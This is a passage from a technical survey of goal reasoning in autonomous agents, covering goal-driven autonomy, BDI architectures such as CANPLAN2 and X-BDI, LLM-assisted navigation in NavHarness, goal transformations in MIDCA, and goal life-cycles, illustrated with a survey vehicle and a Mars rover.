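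The agent uses seven detectors to find discrepancies, including incoming missiles, low fuel and enemy aircraft trying to outflank it. It then applies a set of rules to decide whether a discrepancy warrants a new goal. The planner then fills in templates for manoeuvres, simulates the outcome of each candidate plan, and chooses the one that best matches the preferred scores.

Aha's group tested the TBM in simulated battles between two teams of four aircraft. They generated 100 random starting positions and ran each twice, with the sides swapped. A battle ended when one team lost all its aircraft or after 20 minutes. Against RIPR, an agent designed with the help of former fighter pilots, the TBM won 165 of the 200 battles and lost 5, with no winner in the other 30. Against a version of itself with simpler replacements for all its main components, it won 127 and lost 50.

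The result against RIPR is more lopsided but is weaker evidence about goal reasoning, because the two agents differ in their tactics, planning and weapon models, and RIPR's designers did not build it to deliberate about unexpected events. Specialists in air combat also supplied the TBM's plan templates.

The comparison with reduced versions is fairer because both sides share a basic design. The researchers also tested versions in which only one component was simplified. Across all the reduced versions, the TBM's win rate was between 58% and 154% higher than its opponent's. The TBM changed its goal about five times as often with its full set of detectors as with a detector for incoming missiles only. The results support the claim that an agent fights better when it can detect more kinds of surprise and act on them. However, all seven kinds were on the designers' list, so the battles do not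 test how the TBM would handle a kind that was not.

### Internal motives

A rule such as "if there are pings, retreat" ties one situation to one goal. Some researchers have looked for more general sources of goals, so that designers do not have to foresee every pairing.

*Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) points out a gap in many accounts of where goals come from. In these accounts, an agent adopts a goal only if it believes the goal will help it achieve others it already has. This explains subgoals well, but assumes the agent has some goals to begin with. As an alternative, the paper describes a proposal by Pezzulo and Castelfranchi in which the agent has drives and forms goals by evaluating actual or imagined states against them. For instance, a vehicle with a drive to conserve energy could imagine itself adrift with a flat battery, rate that state badly and form the goal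 of recharging, even if no rule mentions the battery.

Wilson and Aha describe a similar variant of ARTUE, M-ARTUE, which assesses each candidate goal with several reward functions at once. Some reward the agent for exploring what it doesn't yet know, and others for exploiting what it does. The TBM's desires are also motives of a kind, though it still uses rules to decide when to change its goal.

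Motives can cover situations that nobody listed, because the agent can score a state without a rule that names it. The designer still has to choose how strong each motive should be. A vehicle with too strong a drive to explore might form the goal of inspecting every wreck it passes, even though no individual rule is at fault.

### Learned rules for choosing goals

An agent can also learn from an expert which goal suits which situation. Powell and colleagues did this with T-ARTUE, a trainable version of ARTUE that starts without any principles. It stores its experience as cases, each containing a state, a discrepancy, an explanation, the goal the agent selected in response, and that goal's intensity.

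When a new discrepancy occurs, T-ARTUE looks for the most similar case and reuses its goal. A case contains 40 to 70 facts, such as the position of every ship, but usually only one to five matter for choosing a goal. Each fact therefore has a weight, and an old case's similarity to the new situation is the share of the case's total weight that belongs to facts present in both. At first all the weights are equal, so a storm with the ships in different positions can look like a new situation. During training, the agent learns to give more weight to the signs of a storm and less to the ships' positions.

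The expert can help in three ways:

- T-ARTUE can ask which goal to pursue in the current state. The less the situation resembles a stored case, the more likely it is to ask.
- It can look for facts that recur in at least three cases with the same goal, propose a rule such as "if there are signs of a storm, take shelter", and ask the expert to confirm it.
- After a trial, the expert can go through its decisions and correct them. If the agent returned to delivering cargo after a storm while a nearby ship was asking for help, the expert can point out that it should have gone to help.

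Powell and colleagues trained T-ARTUE on versions of SubHunt and Iceberg, with 30 trials of each and ten repetitions. They compared its performance with that of the original ARTUE, which used hand-written principles. When the expert corrected every mistake, T-ARTUE reached 90% of the original's performance after 5 trials of SubHunt and 15 of Iceberg. It asked an average of 26.9 questions during training in SubHunt and 11.2 in Iceberg, and nearly all the Iceberg questions came in the first ten trials.

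The expert's corrections were important. When the expert overlooked some mistakes, T-ARTUE learned more slowly but eventually did almost as well. With no corrections, it sometimes failed catastrophically because it had confidently made a false assumption early on and asked questions only when it was unsure.

The "expert" in these experiments was a program that always gave the right answer, and a person would be slower and less consistent. The benchmark was also a set of hand-written rules. T-ARTUE shows that an agent can learn such rules from examples, which may save a good deal of programming, but the expert still has to judge which goals are worthwhile.

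*Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (2024) represents learned knowledge as rules. If the agent selects a poor goal, a trainer can offer a better one. The system then compares the current situation with the earlier one that led to its choice, and uses the differences as conditions for an exception to the old rule. The old rule still applies in all other situations, so the correction does not change decisions that were already right. The researchers tested the method in a simulated urban search and rescue after an earthquake.

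An agent can also learn without a teacher. Aha mentions a strategy-game agent by Jaidee, Muñoz-Avila and Aha that used reinforcement learning to find out which goals to give each type of unit. That agent learned from a reward, which its designers had to define.

### Predicting goals before they arrive

The agents described so far form a new goal only after a discrepancy or another situation calls for one. Two of the papers that Roberts and colleagues introduce describe agents that anticipate goals. Pozanco, Fernández and Borrajo trained models to predict when goals will appear, so that a planner can consider future goals along with current ones. They demonstrated the approach in a grid world inspired by unmanned aircraft. Fuentetaja, Borrajo and de la Rosa developed a method of anticipating goals that does not depend on a particular subject area. It outperformed planners that only react to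 goals as they arrive, on standard planning problems and in a scenario with an unmanned aircraft.

If the survey vehicle's operator usually followed a survey with a request to inspect the suspicious objects it had found, the vehicle could anticipate that request. It could save enough power for the inspection and end the survey on the side of the region where most of the objects lay. Because the agent is predicting a goal that somebody else will set, it doesn't have to judge in the same way whether the goal is worthwhile. If the prediction is wrong, the vehicle has wasted some effort on preparation, but it has not pursued anything its operator did not ask for.

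### Corrective goals from a multimodal model

Agents built on large pretrained models are less limited by hand-written rules, because they can propose responses to situations that no programmer listed. But *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes current AI systems as mostly reactive about goals, because prompts, predefined objectives or reward functions drive their behaviour.

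Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NavHarness*, published in September 2026, give such a model a limited ability to set goals. Their system guides a robot through an unfamiliar building according to a written instruction, using only a forward-facing camera. One component, the Goal Agent, produces a local goal gₖ and a question qₖ for checking whether the robot has achieved it:

(gₖ, qₖ) = G(x, o, c)

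Here x is the instruction, o is the current camera image and c is a record of what has happened so far. A goal might be to go to the yellow chair and then turn left. After each short sequence of movements, another component, the Verify Agent, answers the question from the new image and reports any condition the robot has not met. If the question is whether a green sofa and a doorway are both visible after a turn, and the image shows only the sofa, the goal is not yet complete.

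The system corresponds fairly closely to GDA. The question serves as the expectation, and the Verify Agent detects discrepancies and supplies part of the explanation. If the robot unexpectedly finds itself at a stairway, the Goal Agent replaces the current goal with a corrective one, to return to the corridor, and the robot then resumes its route. The designers didn't need a rule about stairways because the model can interpret the scene and suggest what to do. The system condenses its detailed record of a stretch of the route only after the Verify Agent confirms that the robot achieved its goal, so it doesn't treat a replaced goal as a finished one.

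Shi and colleagues compared NavHarness with Codex CLI, OpenAI's general-purpose command-line agent, on 100 simulated routes from each of two benchmarks. Both systems used the same model and camera views.

| Underlying model | Benchmark | Codex CLI | NavHarness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | R2R-CE | 74.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-6-Astra | RxR-CE (generally longer routes) | 76.3% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | R2R-CE | 62.6% | 67.0% |
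| GPT-5.6-Sol | RxR-CE (generally longer routes) | 28.0% | 34.0% |

Each benchmark had only 100 routes, so any one of these differences could be due to chance, but NavHarness did better in all four comparisons. On a four-legged robot, it succeeded in 20 of 24 trials over eight real routes, while the best navigation model it was compared with succeeded in half of its trials. Shi and colleagues did not test goal generation and verification separately, so either could be responsible for most of the improvement, and a robot that only checked its progress more carefully might do about as well.

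NavHarness forms only subgoals. The instruction x stays fixed and constrains every local goal, and the Goal Agent cannot replace it. The robot returns to the corridor only because the route in its instruction passes through there. The underwater vehicle, by contrast, would have good reason to get away from a hostile vessel even if its survey had been called off.

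## How a belief-desire-intention agent handles goals

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model is more than twenty years older than goal-driven autonomy (GDA) and already had one step for producing desires and another for choosing among them. So in theory, a BDI agent reasons about its goals. But in many programming languages built on the model, a goal does little more than trigger a plan that the designer wrote in advance.

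### Intentions as a limit on deliberation

To keep agents from deliberating too long while the world changed, Bratman and colleagues had them commit to a plan. *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (Rao and Georgeff, 2013), a conference paper that first appeared in 1991, draws on Bratman's work to describe two effects of this commitment.

An intention gives the agent problems to solve. Once the survey vehicle intends to survey a region tonight, it has to work out how to get there, and it can stop considering whether to go. An intention also rules out options that conflict with it, so the vehicle doesn't have to compare the survey with inspecting a wreck in the opposite direction, or with everything else it could do on the same battery charge.

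Classical decision theory assumes that an agent weighs every alternative before it acts. Rao and Georgeff object that a real agent may not even be able to list the alternatives. Intentions let the agent deliberate a little at a time over a short list of options.

A strict filter may rule out something the agent ought to do. For example, it would exclude retreating from a hostile vessel because that conflicts with the survey. Bratman and colleagues therefore included an override, which lets the agent consider certain urgent options despite the conflict. An agent's commitment strategy determines how readily it should give up an intention.

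### The BDI loop

Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, describe the standard reasoning cycle. If B, D and I stand for the agent's current beliefs, desires and intentions, the cycle looks like this:

```
repeat
    p    ← observations from the sensors
    B    ← revise(B, p)                  belief revision
    D    ← options(B, I)                 option generation
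    I    ← filter(B, D, I)               filtering into intentions
    plan ← select(library, B, I)         plan selection
    carry out the next step of the plan  execution
```

Suppose the vehicle is surveying when it hears a ping.

1. **Belief revision.** The vehicle adds the ping to its beliefs, along with the conclusion that a hostile vessel is in range. It removes its earlier belief that the area was empty, because the two conflict.
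2. **Option generation.** From its beliefs and current intentions, it produces a set of desires. These now include being at the safe point as well as finishing the survey, and they don't have to be compatible.
3. **Filtering.** It selects desires that are achievable and consistent with one another, and these become its intentions. In this case it keeps the safe point and leaves out the survey.
4. **Plan selection.** It searches its plan library for a recipe that leads to the safe point and suits the current situation.
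5. **Execution.** It carries out one step and returns to the top of the loop, so a new observation can affect its next choice.

Most parts of GDA have a rough counterpart in this loop, but two do not.

| Part of GDA | Closest BDI step | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations for each action | None | A library plan normally states when to use it, but not what the agent should observe after each step |
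| Discrepancy detection | Belief revision | The agent compares observations with its earlier beliefs, not with a plan's predictions |
| Explanation generation | None | The designer can write a plan for diagnosing a particular fault, but the loop has no general step for it |
| Goal formulation | Option generation | This step can produce a goal without a surprise |
| Goal management | Filtering | The agent looks for a consistent set of goals |
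| Planning | Plan selection | The agent retrieves a plan instead of computing one |

The lack of expectations matters most when something fails to happen. Many BDI programs respond to events, such as a change in the agent's beliefs. If a current keeps the vehicle from reaching the start location, that failure is not an event, so the designer has to anticipate the problem, perhaps by adding a time limit. A GDA agent would notice that its position differed from the one its plan predicted.

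However, a BDI agent can respond to news that doesn't contradict its plan, such as the convoy's change of route. It adds the news to its beliefs and can then consider it when generating options.

The ping example also leaves out the need for an explanation. The GDA version of the vehicle searched for events that could account for the sound. A BDI designer would more likely write a rule that goes straight from "ping" to "hostile vessel", which works only if nothing else could have caused the ping. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) describes MIDCA, an architecture that includes a general mechanism for diagnosis. A second reasoning cycle inspects a record of the first. If it finds an anomaly, it looks for the cause and can change the agent's planner or how the agent handles goals.

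### Whether BDI agents already reason about goals

In Rao and Georgeff's formal theory, an agent forms both its goals and its intentions by deliberating. Their example is a politician called Phil, who can stand again for the House of Representatives, run for the Senate or retire. Phil believes all three options are open, but he does not seriously consider retiring, so it is not one of his goals. If he stands for the House again, he is sure to keep his seat, which is worth 200 to him. Winning a Senate seat is worth 300, and losing the Senate race is worth 100.

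If Phil's chance of winning is p, running for the Senate has an expected value of 300p + 100(1 − p), which is more than 200 if p is above one half. He can commission an opinion poll to improve his estimate of p before he decides. The option he chooses becomes his intention. He first discards the possible futures he does not want to pursue, then those that are not the best.

BDI software is usually simpler than the philosophy behind it. Braubach and Pokahr's *Representing Long-Term and Interest BDI Goals* describes how the meaning of "goal" narrowed as researchers turned that philosophy into programs. For Bratman, desires could be vague and could conflict. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, goals became formulas describing states of the world. In the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), an early BDI architecture, and in the programming language AgentSpeak(L), a goal is a short-lived event that triggers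 a suitable plan.

Programs of this kind choose among different ways of handling an event. If the event is a request to travel to the start location, the agent might choose between a fast route and a quiet one, but it does not evaluate whether to go there. PRS assumes that an agent's goals never conflict, so the programmer has to ensure that they don't.

In PRS, goals also don't exist apart from the plans that serve them, so PRS treats a goal as finished when no more plans are available for it, even if the agent hasn't achieved it. Braubach and Pokahr argue that an agent should be able to keep a goal that it can't currently act on. For example, the vehicle's goal might be for the hostile vessel to leave the area. It can't make the vessel leave, but keeping the goal active could stop it from adopting another goal that would attract attention. Braubach and Pokahr added such "interest goals"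 to Jadex, a BDI system that represents goals separately from events and plans.

So whether a BDI agent reasons about its goals depends on the language and how the designer uses it. An AgentSpeak(L) agent with a rule for pings would retreat from a hostile vessel much as Aha's vehicle did. But Aha's vehicle ranked the goal of retreating against its survey, and a basic AgentSpeak(L) agent has no comparable list of goals to rank.

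### Event-goals and declarative goals

Sardina and Padgham, in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, examine what goes wrong when a language treats goals too simply. A plan in a typical BDI library has the form e : ψ ← P. Here e is the event that the plan handles, ψ is a condition that the agent must believe, and P is the plan's body. The vehicle's library might contain two plans for the same event:

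- travel(start) : battery is over half full ← take the fast route
- travel(start) : no condition ← take the slow route

A request to handle such an event is an event-goal. If the fast route fails, many BDI systems try the slow one, which makes the agent fairly robust without any planning. But once a plan finishes, the agent normally assumes it succeeded, so if a current has pushed the vehicle off course, the vehicle may start surveying in the wrong place.

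A declarative goal also specifies when the goal has succeeded or failed. Sardina and Padgham write it as Goal(φₛ, !e, φ_f), where φₛ is the condition the agent wants to bring about, !e is the event-goal it uses to do so, and φ_f is a condition under which it should give up. For the survey, φₛ could be "the region is surveyed" and φ_f could be "the region is closed". If the plan ends with part of the region unsurveyed, the agent can try again. If another vehicle has already supplied the missing data, the goal succeeds at once.

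Sardina and Padgham found several faults in how earlier languages handled goals. AgentSpeak(L) allows an agent to drop a whole intention as soon as it cannot take the next step, even if the obstacle is temporary. CAN and its successor CANPLAN have declarative goals, but they sometimes leave an agent pursuing a goal that it has already achieved or that has become impossible. They can also make an agent overcommit to a subgoal.

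They illustrate the last problem with a thirsty agent that goes to a shop for a can of soda. The soda has sold out, but the shop has bottled water. An AgentSpeak(L) agent may give up on quenching its thirst, while a CAN agent may wait indefinitely for more soda. A sensible agent would give up on the soda and buy the water.

The CANPLAN2 language makes two main changes. At the end of every cycle, the agent checks its active declarative goals against its beliefs and drops any that have succeeded or failed. When a plan for a subgoal gets stuck, the agent restarts the subgoal only if there is another way to pursue it. Otherwise, it can look for a different way to achieve the higher-level goal.

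Sardina and Padgham prove that a CANPLAN2 agent drops a declarative goal only if it believes that the goal has succeeded or failed, or if the goal no longer serves a higher-level one. Since a top-level goal serves no higher one, the agent drops it only if it believes that the goal has succeeded or failed. If the convoy changes route, the vehicle will keep surveying a region the convoy no longer needs, unless the designer included that case in the goal's failure condition.

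The proof also does not rule out every kind of overcommitment. Sardina and Padgham assume that if a plan's condition holds, there is good reason to expect the plan to work. A vehicle with a faulty sensor could violate that assumption. It could complete the survey pattern, find that it had no usable data, and start again, because the same plan would always be available.

CANPLAN2 also lets an agent adopt top-level goals on its own initiative. The designer supplies a "motivation library" of rules that connect a belief to a declarative goal. In an example that Sardina and Padgham adapt from Rao, a cleaning robot adopts the goal of a clean room if it believes that it isn't busy and that the room is dirty. Like ARTUE's hand-written principles, these rules cover only situations that the designer foresaw.

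Unlike the full BDI loop, CANPLAN2 does not check whether a new goal conflicts with existing ones. The vehicle could adopt the goal of reaching the safe point while its survey was still active, then alternate between steps towards each. Sardina and Padgham suggest letting the agent adopt a new goal only if it is compatible with all its active goals. On its own, that rule would prevent the vehicle from retreating while the survey was active. The vehicle needs to suspend the survey and resume it later, but CANPLAN2 cannot suspend goals.

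### Plan libraries and built-in planners

A plan library makes an agent fast, but the agent can do only what its library allows. Meneguzzi, Zorzo and colleagues point out in *Incorporating Planning into BDI Systems* that this limits the agent's ability to cope with unforeseen situations. Even if a designer could write a plan for every conceivable situation, the library would be so large that it would lose some of its speed advantage.

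An obvious remedy is to give the agent a planner. Meneguzzi and colleagues show that the translation into a planning problem is simple. The agent's beliefs become the initial state, its available actions become the planner's actions, and its selected goals become the goal state. They applied this to X-BDI, an agent model whose built-in reasoning could generate plans but was notably slow. They replaced that part with Graphplan, a general-purpose planning algorithm, and used the result to model an agent that controls a production cell in a factory.

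Each desire in X-BDI has a priority and a condition for when it applies. The agent first collects the desires that it hasn't yet satisfied and whose conditions hold. It then looks among these for the most preferred set of desires that are consistent with each other and that the planner can achieve. The desires in that set become its "primary intentions", and the actions in the plan become its "relative intentions".

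Suppose the vehicle has desires to finish its survey, inspect an object that looks like a mine, and return before dawn. If the planner finds no plan that achieves all three, the vehicle has to pursue a smaller set, such as the survey and the return. Choosing that set can take a lot of computation, because ten desires give over a thousand possible combinations.

Graphplan finds a plan if one exists and otherwise proves that none does, but only for the problem as the agent describes it. If the agent doesn't know about fishing nets across its route, it may commit to an impossible goal.

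Other systems use a planner only when the plan library fails. In AgentSpeak(PL), which Meneguzzi and Luck introduced in 2007, the designer can write a declarative goal into a plan. The agent first tries the ordinary plans for that goal. If none works, it uses a planner to combine plans from its library into a new one, based on their preconditions and expected effects. A later version can store the new plan for future use, along with the conditions under which it should work.

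CANPLAN uses a planner for a different purpose, which is to check how the plan chosen for one subgoal will affect later ones. An ordinary BDI agent doesn't check this. With its battery just over half full, the vehicle might take the fast route to the region and then find that it has too little power for the survey. The slow route would have left enough, but the vehicle can't recover the power it has used.

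CANPLAN avoids this through hierarchical planning, in which a planner repeatedly breaks a large task into smaller ones until only basic actions remain. The plans in a BDI library already describe such breakdowns, so the planner can use them directly. At points the designer has marked, the agent simulates the available choices to the end and begins only if it finds a combination that works. Because the planner considers only combinations that the library permits, the search is usually much smaller than planning from scratch, but it cannot produce a new kind of plan.

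Looking ahead is most useful when mistakes are serious or irreversible and the agent has time to think. Propice-plan, which Despouys and Ingrand developed in 1999, checks its future choices whenever time allows. In their blast furnace example, the agent was sometimes idle for hours between tasks. If it predicted that no plan would apply to a future goal, it first tried to insert another plan from its library that would fix the problem. It planned from scratch only if that failed.

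These planners give a BDI agent new ways to achieve its goals, or help it choose better among the ways it has, but they do not give it new top-level goals. X-BDI comes closest, because its planner helps determine which desires the agent adopts, but the designer still writes the desires and sets their priorities. For example, a planner might find the vehicle a safer route away from a hostile vessel, but it would not give the vehicle a reason to leave if nobody had included safety among its desires.

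### Machine learning and language models

Machine learning could help with any step of the loop, but researchers have concentrated on a few. Agiollo and Omicini reviewed 98 papers that apply machine learning to BDI agents or to agents with similar parts. Half used large language models (LLMs). The counts below overlap because some papers cover several steps.

| Part of the BDI agent | Papers using machine learning |
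|---|---|
| Planning, including plan selection | 62 |
| Representing beliefs | 46 |
| Revising beliefs | 7 |
| Filtering desires into intentions | 3 |
| Generating options | 0 |

Researchers have therefore done the least work on the two steps that matter most for goal reasoning. Agiollo and Omicini suggest this is because those steps need to be reliable, while a learned model's output is hard to verify. An LLM that hallucinates could lead an agent to consider irrelevant intentions. Agiollo and Omicini propose having a model generate the options and a symbolic program check them.

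The zero in the table means that no paper in the review treats option generation as a separate step that somebody could inspect or test. Learned models may still have proposed goals. Many of the agents in the review were not designed as BDI agents, so Agiollo and Omicini had to decide which parts of each agent corresponded to which step. They note that option generation may happen implicitly in systems where one model does most of the reasoning.

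Even the three papers on filtering have little to do with top-level goals. One describes DECKARD, which uses an LLM to break a goal into subgoals and then checks and refines them through reinforcement learning. These subgoals, like those of the navigation robot in NavHarness, are steps towards a goal the agent already has.

A BDI agent can also use a language model for only part of its reasoning. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes one such agent, NatBDI, which stores its beliefs as sentences. Developers write its plans in a restricted form of English, and a language model checks whether the agent's beliefs imply that a plan's condition is true. If the survey vehicle worked this way, it could match the belief that "a regular pinging is coming from the north" to a plan for when "another vessel is using sonar". A conventional BDI agent would need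 a rule connecting the two descriptions.

When NatBDI finds no suitable plan, it falls back on a policy learned through reinforcement learning. The policy lets the agent act in situations its developers did not cover, but like the built-in planners, it supplies new means of reaching goals, not new top-level goals.

LLMs may have more influence over top-level goals when they interpret instructions. Bădică and colleagues suggest that an LLM could turn a vague request into concrete goals for a BDI agent. If an operator asked the vehicle to "keep an eye on the strait this week", the LLM might produce one goal to patrol it every night and another to report any vessel that stopped there. The operator would have set the task, but the LLM would have decided much of what it involved. Agiollo and Omicini describe two systems from 2025, by Frering and colleagues and by Gatti and colleagues, in which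 people give a BDI agent its goals in conversation and the agent then chooses its plans by purely symbolic methods.

This division of labour keeps the choice of plan predictable, but it can't correct a mistake in the goal itself. Bădică and colleagues list hallucination among the main problems of combining LLMs with BDI agents, along with slow responses and answers that vary from one run to the next. If an LLM wrongly concluded that a fishing boat was hostile, the vehicle would abandon its survey even if the rest of the loop worked perfectly.

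### When a task counts as an intention

Many LLM agents have a task list, or a field that records what the agent is currently working on. Fan and Lan argue that the contents of that field should be called an intention only if the program also records why the commitment is still active and which events would allow the agent to continue, delegate, suspend or abandon it.

For the survey vehicle, a plain task field might contain only "survey region B: in progress". By Fan and Lan's standard, an intention would need something more like this:

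- **Task:** survey region B.
- **Reason:** a convoy will pass through on Friday.
- **Suspend if:** a hostile vessel is in range.
- **Abandon if:** the convoy takes another route, or the region becomes inaccessible.

If the convoy changed course, a vehicle with the fuller record could connect the news to its survey and stop. An LLM with only the task field might still work out that the survey was pointless if its conversation history happened to include the reason for the survey. But the program would not make it check, or stop it from abandoning the survey for a bad reason.

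Fan and Lan compared ten older architectures, including BDI, with LLM-based systems available up to July 2026. They found hybrids of BDI and LLMs that keep explicit beliefs, desires and intentions and use them to control the agent as it runs. They found no reusable component that covered the whole course of a commitment, including continuing, suspending, delegating and abandoning it. Their ratings are provisional because only one person coded the systems, and Fan and Lan do not claim to have covered the whole field.

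The older BDI languages do not fully meet this standard either. Sardina and Padgham could define when an agent should drop a declarative goal, but saw no clear way to do the same for an event-goal, because nothing in it indicates why the agent is carrying it out. Even a declarative goal in CANPLAN2 has only success and failure conditions. The agent has no record of the reason for a top-level goal, so the designer has to know the reason and work out beforehand which events would make the goal pointless.

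## Operations on goals and the life-cycle of a goal

Neither CANPLAN2 nor GDA specifies how an agent should suspend a goal and resume it later, as the survey vehicle must when it hears pings. Some researchers have tried to fill this gap by listing the operations that an agent can perform on a goal. Others have tried to fill it by defining a goal life-cycle, which is the set of states a goal can pass through and the permitted transitions between them.

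### Goal transformations

Aha summarises a formal model by Cox in which goal reasoning is a function β(s, g) → g′ that takes the current state s and goal g and returns a goal g′, which may be the same as g. This differs from the function F_g : S → G, which assigns a goal to each state regardless of what the agent is doing. With β, a vehicle that detects engine noise can respond differently depending on whether it is heading home or in the middle of a survey.

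The agent builds up its response from a set Δ of elementary transformations, each of which turns one goal into another. If it applies δ₁, then δ₂, and so on, the result is

δₙ(… δ₂(δ₁(g)) …) = g′

The set can include:

- identity, which leaves the goal as it is;
- deletion, which removes the goal;
- subgoaling, which replaces the goal with a step towards it;
- generalisation, which replaces the goal with a less demanding one of the same type, and its inverse, specialisation;
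- insertion, which adds a goal that need not come from any existing one.

GDA agents mostly insert and delete goals. Generalisation is useful when the agent can't achieve its goal but could achieve something similar.

Suppose the operator wants a fine survey of a region 1 km long and 800 m wide, with strips 10 m apart. That takes 80 strips, or 80 km of travel, but the vehicle has only enough power for 50 km, so the planner reports that no plan exists. Like an action in a planning problem, a transformation has preconditions. Generalisation requires the agent's knowledge to contain a broader category that includes the current goal. "Finely surveyed" is a special case of "surveyed", so β can return "surveyed" as the new goal g′. The agent then plans for g′ and finds a 40 km route with strips 20 m apart.

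This is a change of goal because the final state falls short of what the operator asked for. The vehicle could instead have kept the fine spacing and surveyed only half the region. If the mines are small, that might be much more useful to the navy. The formalism can represent either choice, but it doesn't determine which is closer to the operator's purpose.

### Goal change in MIDCA

Cox and two colleagues tested generalisation in MIDCA, the architecture in which a second reasoning cycle inspects a record of the first. They used a version of the blocks world, a standard planning exercise in which an agent stacks blocks on a table, and added a limited supply of mortar. The agent's initial goal was always to build towers with mortar between the blocks, and generalisation changed "A is cemented onto B" to "A is on B".

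They describe two places where an agent could make this change. One is inside a hierarchical planner, whose rules can check for mortar and use a different method if there is none. The agent then changes its goal without extra reasoning cycles, but the designer has to write the alternatives into the planner's rules.

The other is MIDCA's second cycle. In their example, the planner needs three pieces of mortar but has only one, so it returns no plan. The second cycle expects planning to produce a non-empty plan, so it treats this result as an anomaly. It adopts the goal of having an achievable goal, and its plan is a single action that transforms the original goal. The first cycle then selects the new goal and plans for it. This works with any planner, but the planner first has to fail or issue a warning.

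A finished tower earned one point for each block and one for each cemented joint, so a tower of four blocks scored 7 with mortar and 4 without. The researchers ran 260 instances of MIDCA, varying the amount of mortar and the number of goals, and expressed each score as a percentage of what the agent would have earned with mortar in every tower. With enough mortar, agents performed equally well whether or not they could change their goals. When mortar was scarce, the agent that could change its goals scored higher, and the score of the agent with fixed goals fell to zero in some conditions.

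The result follows almost directly from the scoring, because an uncemented tower earned more than half the points and the agent with fixed goals could not build one. The experiment shows that goal change works inside the architecture. It doesn't test whether an agent can judge which weaker goal is an acceptable substitute, because the designers had already decided to accept an uncemented tower.

Cox and colleagues acknowledge they do not address how an agent should decide between changing its plan and changing its goal. They also warn against using goal operations too freely. An agent that is allowed to delete goals whenever they are difficult could delete all of them, and a plan that does nothing would then count as a success.

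### A life-cycle for BDI agents

The function β returns a goal to pursue now, but the vehicle also has to keep track of goals that it isn't pursuing. Harland, Morley and colleagues (2013), in *An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents*, define a life-cycle for this purpose. They write an achievement goal as

achieve(κ, S, F)

where κ is the context in which the goal applies, such as "the vehicle is at sea", and S and F are success and failure conditions like those in CANPLAN2.

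A maintenance goal has three more parts:

maintain(κ, C, R, P, S, F)

C is the condition to keep true, and R and P are achievement goals. The agent adopts R, the recovery goal, if C becomes false, and P, the preventative goal, if it predicts that C will become false. For a battery reserve, C could be "charge is at least 10%", and R and P could both be "the battery is fully charged".

A goal can be in one of four main states:

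- **Pending:** the agent is considering the goal but not acting on it.
- **Monitoring:** the agent is checking the condition of a maintenance goal, which currently holds.
- **Active:** the agent is pursuing an achievement goal, or restoring or protecting the condition of a maintenance goal.
- **Suspended:** the agent has put the goal aside and may resume it.

A fifth state, Aborting, is for goals the agent has given up but still has to clean up after. The agent can move goals between these states as follows.

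| Operation | Type of goal | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consider | Both | New | Pending |
| Activate | Achievement | Pending | Active |
| Activate | Maintenance | Pending | Monitoring |
| Respond | Maintenance | Monitoring | Active |
| Suspend | Both | Pending, Monitoring or Active | Suspended |
| Reconsider | Both | Suspended | Pending |
| Reactivate | Achievement | Suspended | Active |
| Reactivate | Maintenance | Suspended or Active | Monitoring |
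| Re-respond | Maintenance | Suspended | Active |
| Abort | Both | Pending or Monitoring | Discarded |
| Abort | Both | Active or Suspended | Aborting, then discarded |
| Drop | Both | Any of the four main states | Discarded |

Some transitions, such as suspending a survey to save power, require the agent to decide. Others happen automatically when a condition becomes true. For example, an agent always drops an achievement goal once it has succeeded, and always responds when a maintenance condition fails.

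Changes to goals take priority over actions. In each cycle, the agent updates its beliefs, makes every goal transition that is due, finds a plan for each active goal that lacks one, and only then carries out the next steps of its plans. The vehicle therefore can't start another strip of the survey while a decision to suspend the survey is pending.

### Suspending, resuming and aborting

To drop a goal, the agent stops any plans for it and deletes them. This is enough if the goal has succeeded, but stopping a plan halfway can leave a vehicle still towing a sensor, or another vehicle waiting for its data. To abort a goal, the agent therefore runs an abort method before discarding it. In Harland and colleagues' example, this method makes a Mars rover notify mission control that it is abandoning an experiment.

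Suspending a goal can also require work, such as reeling in the sensor, which the designer can specify in a suspend method. The agent can attach a reconsideration condition to the suspended goal as a reminder of when to look at it again. If the condition is "no pings for 20 minutes", the agent does not have to resume the survey at that point, and it may resume earlier.

The world may have changed since the goal was suspended, so a resume method checks whether the old plan still works. The survey plan might have the vehicle start strip 13 from the end of strip 12, but the vehicle is now at the safe point. It has to add a journey back or make a new plan. Harland and colleagues assume that suspend, resume and abort methods never fail, which is optimistic for a vehicle at sea. Their formal rules also leave out suspend and resume methods, so when an agent resumes an achievement goal, it just looks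 for a plan again.

When an agent suspends, resumes, aborts or drops a goal, it does the same to the goal's subgoals. If the vehicle suspends its survey while travelling to the start location, it suspends the journey too. A change to a subgoal does not necessarily apply to the goal above it, because if a subgoal fails, the agent may have other ways to achieve the higher goal.

Two of the rules could cause trouble for the vehicle. First, if an agent finds no plan for an active achievement goal, it drops the goal. Harland and colleagues considered suspending the goal instead, but thought this could leave the agent with many suspended goals. A vehicle that found its region closed off by fishing nets would therefore drop the survey and not resume it, even if the nets were gone by morning. Second, if a recovery goal fails, the agent drops the maintenance goal that produced it. A vehicle that failed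 to reach its safe point would stop trying to avoid hostile vessels, unless it had some other provision for emergencies.

Harland and colleagues demonstrate the life-cycle on a simulated day for a Mars rover. The rover starts a four-step experiment. During the third step it predicts that its battery will run low, so it suspends the experiment, recharges and resumes. It then sees an interesting rock and suspends the experiment again to examine it. By the time it finishes examining the rock, dusk is close and it must return to base, so it aborts the experiment and saves the partial results.

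Harland and colleagues checked the example with a prototype of about 750 lines of Prolog. The prototype shows that the rules work together, but they wrote the rover's priorities into the rules for that day. For example, one rule suspends the experiment whenever the battery goal becomes active. The life-cycle specifies what happens after the agent decides to suspend a goal, and they explicitly leave open how the agent should decide.

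### A life-cycle based on refinement

In 2014, Aha's group proposed a different life-cycle, based on how planners narrow down their options. Roberts, Vattam and colleagues describe goal reasoning as refinement in *Iterative Goal Refinement for Robotics*. At first, any way of achieving the goal is a candidate. Each decision adds constraints that rule out some candidates, until the agent has one it can carry out.

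The agent stores what it has decided about a goal g in a goal node:

N_g = ⟨C_g, X_g, x, o⟩

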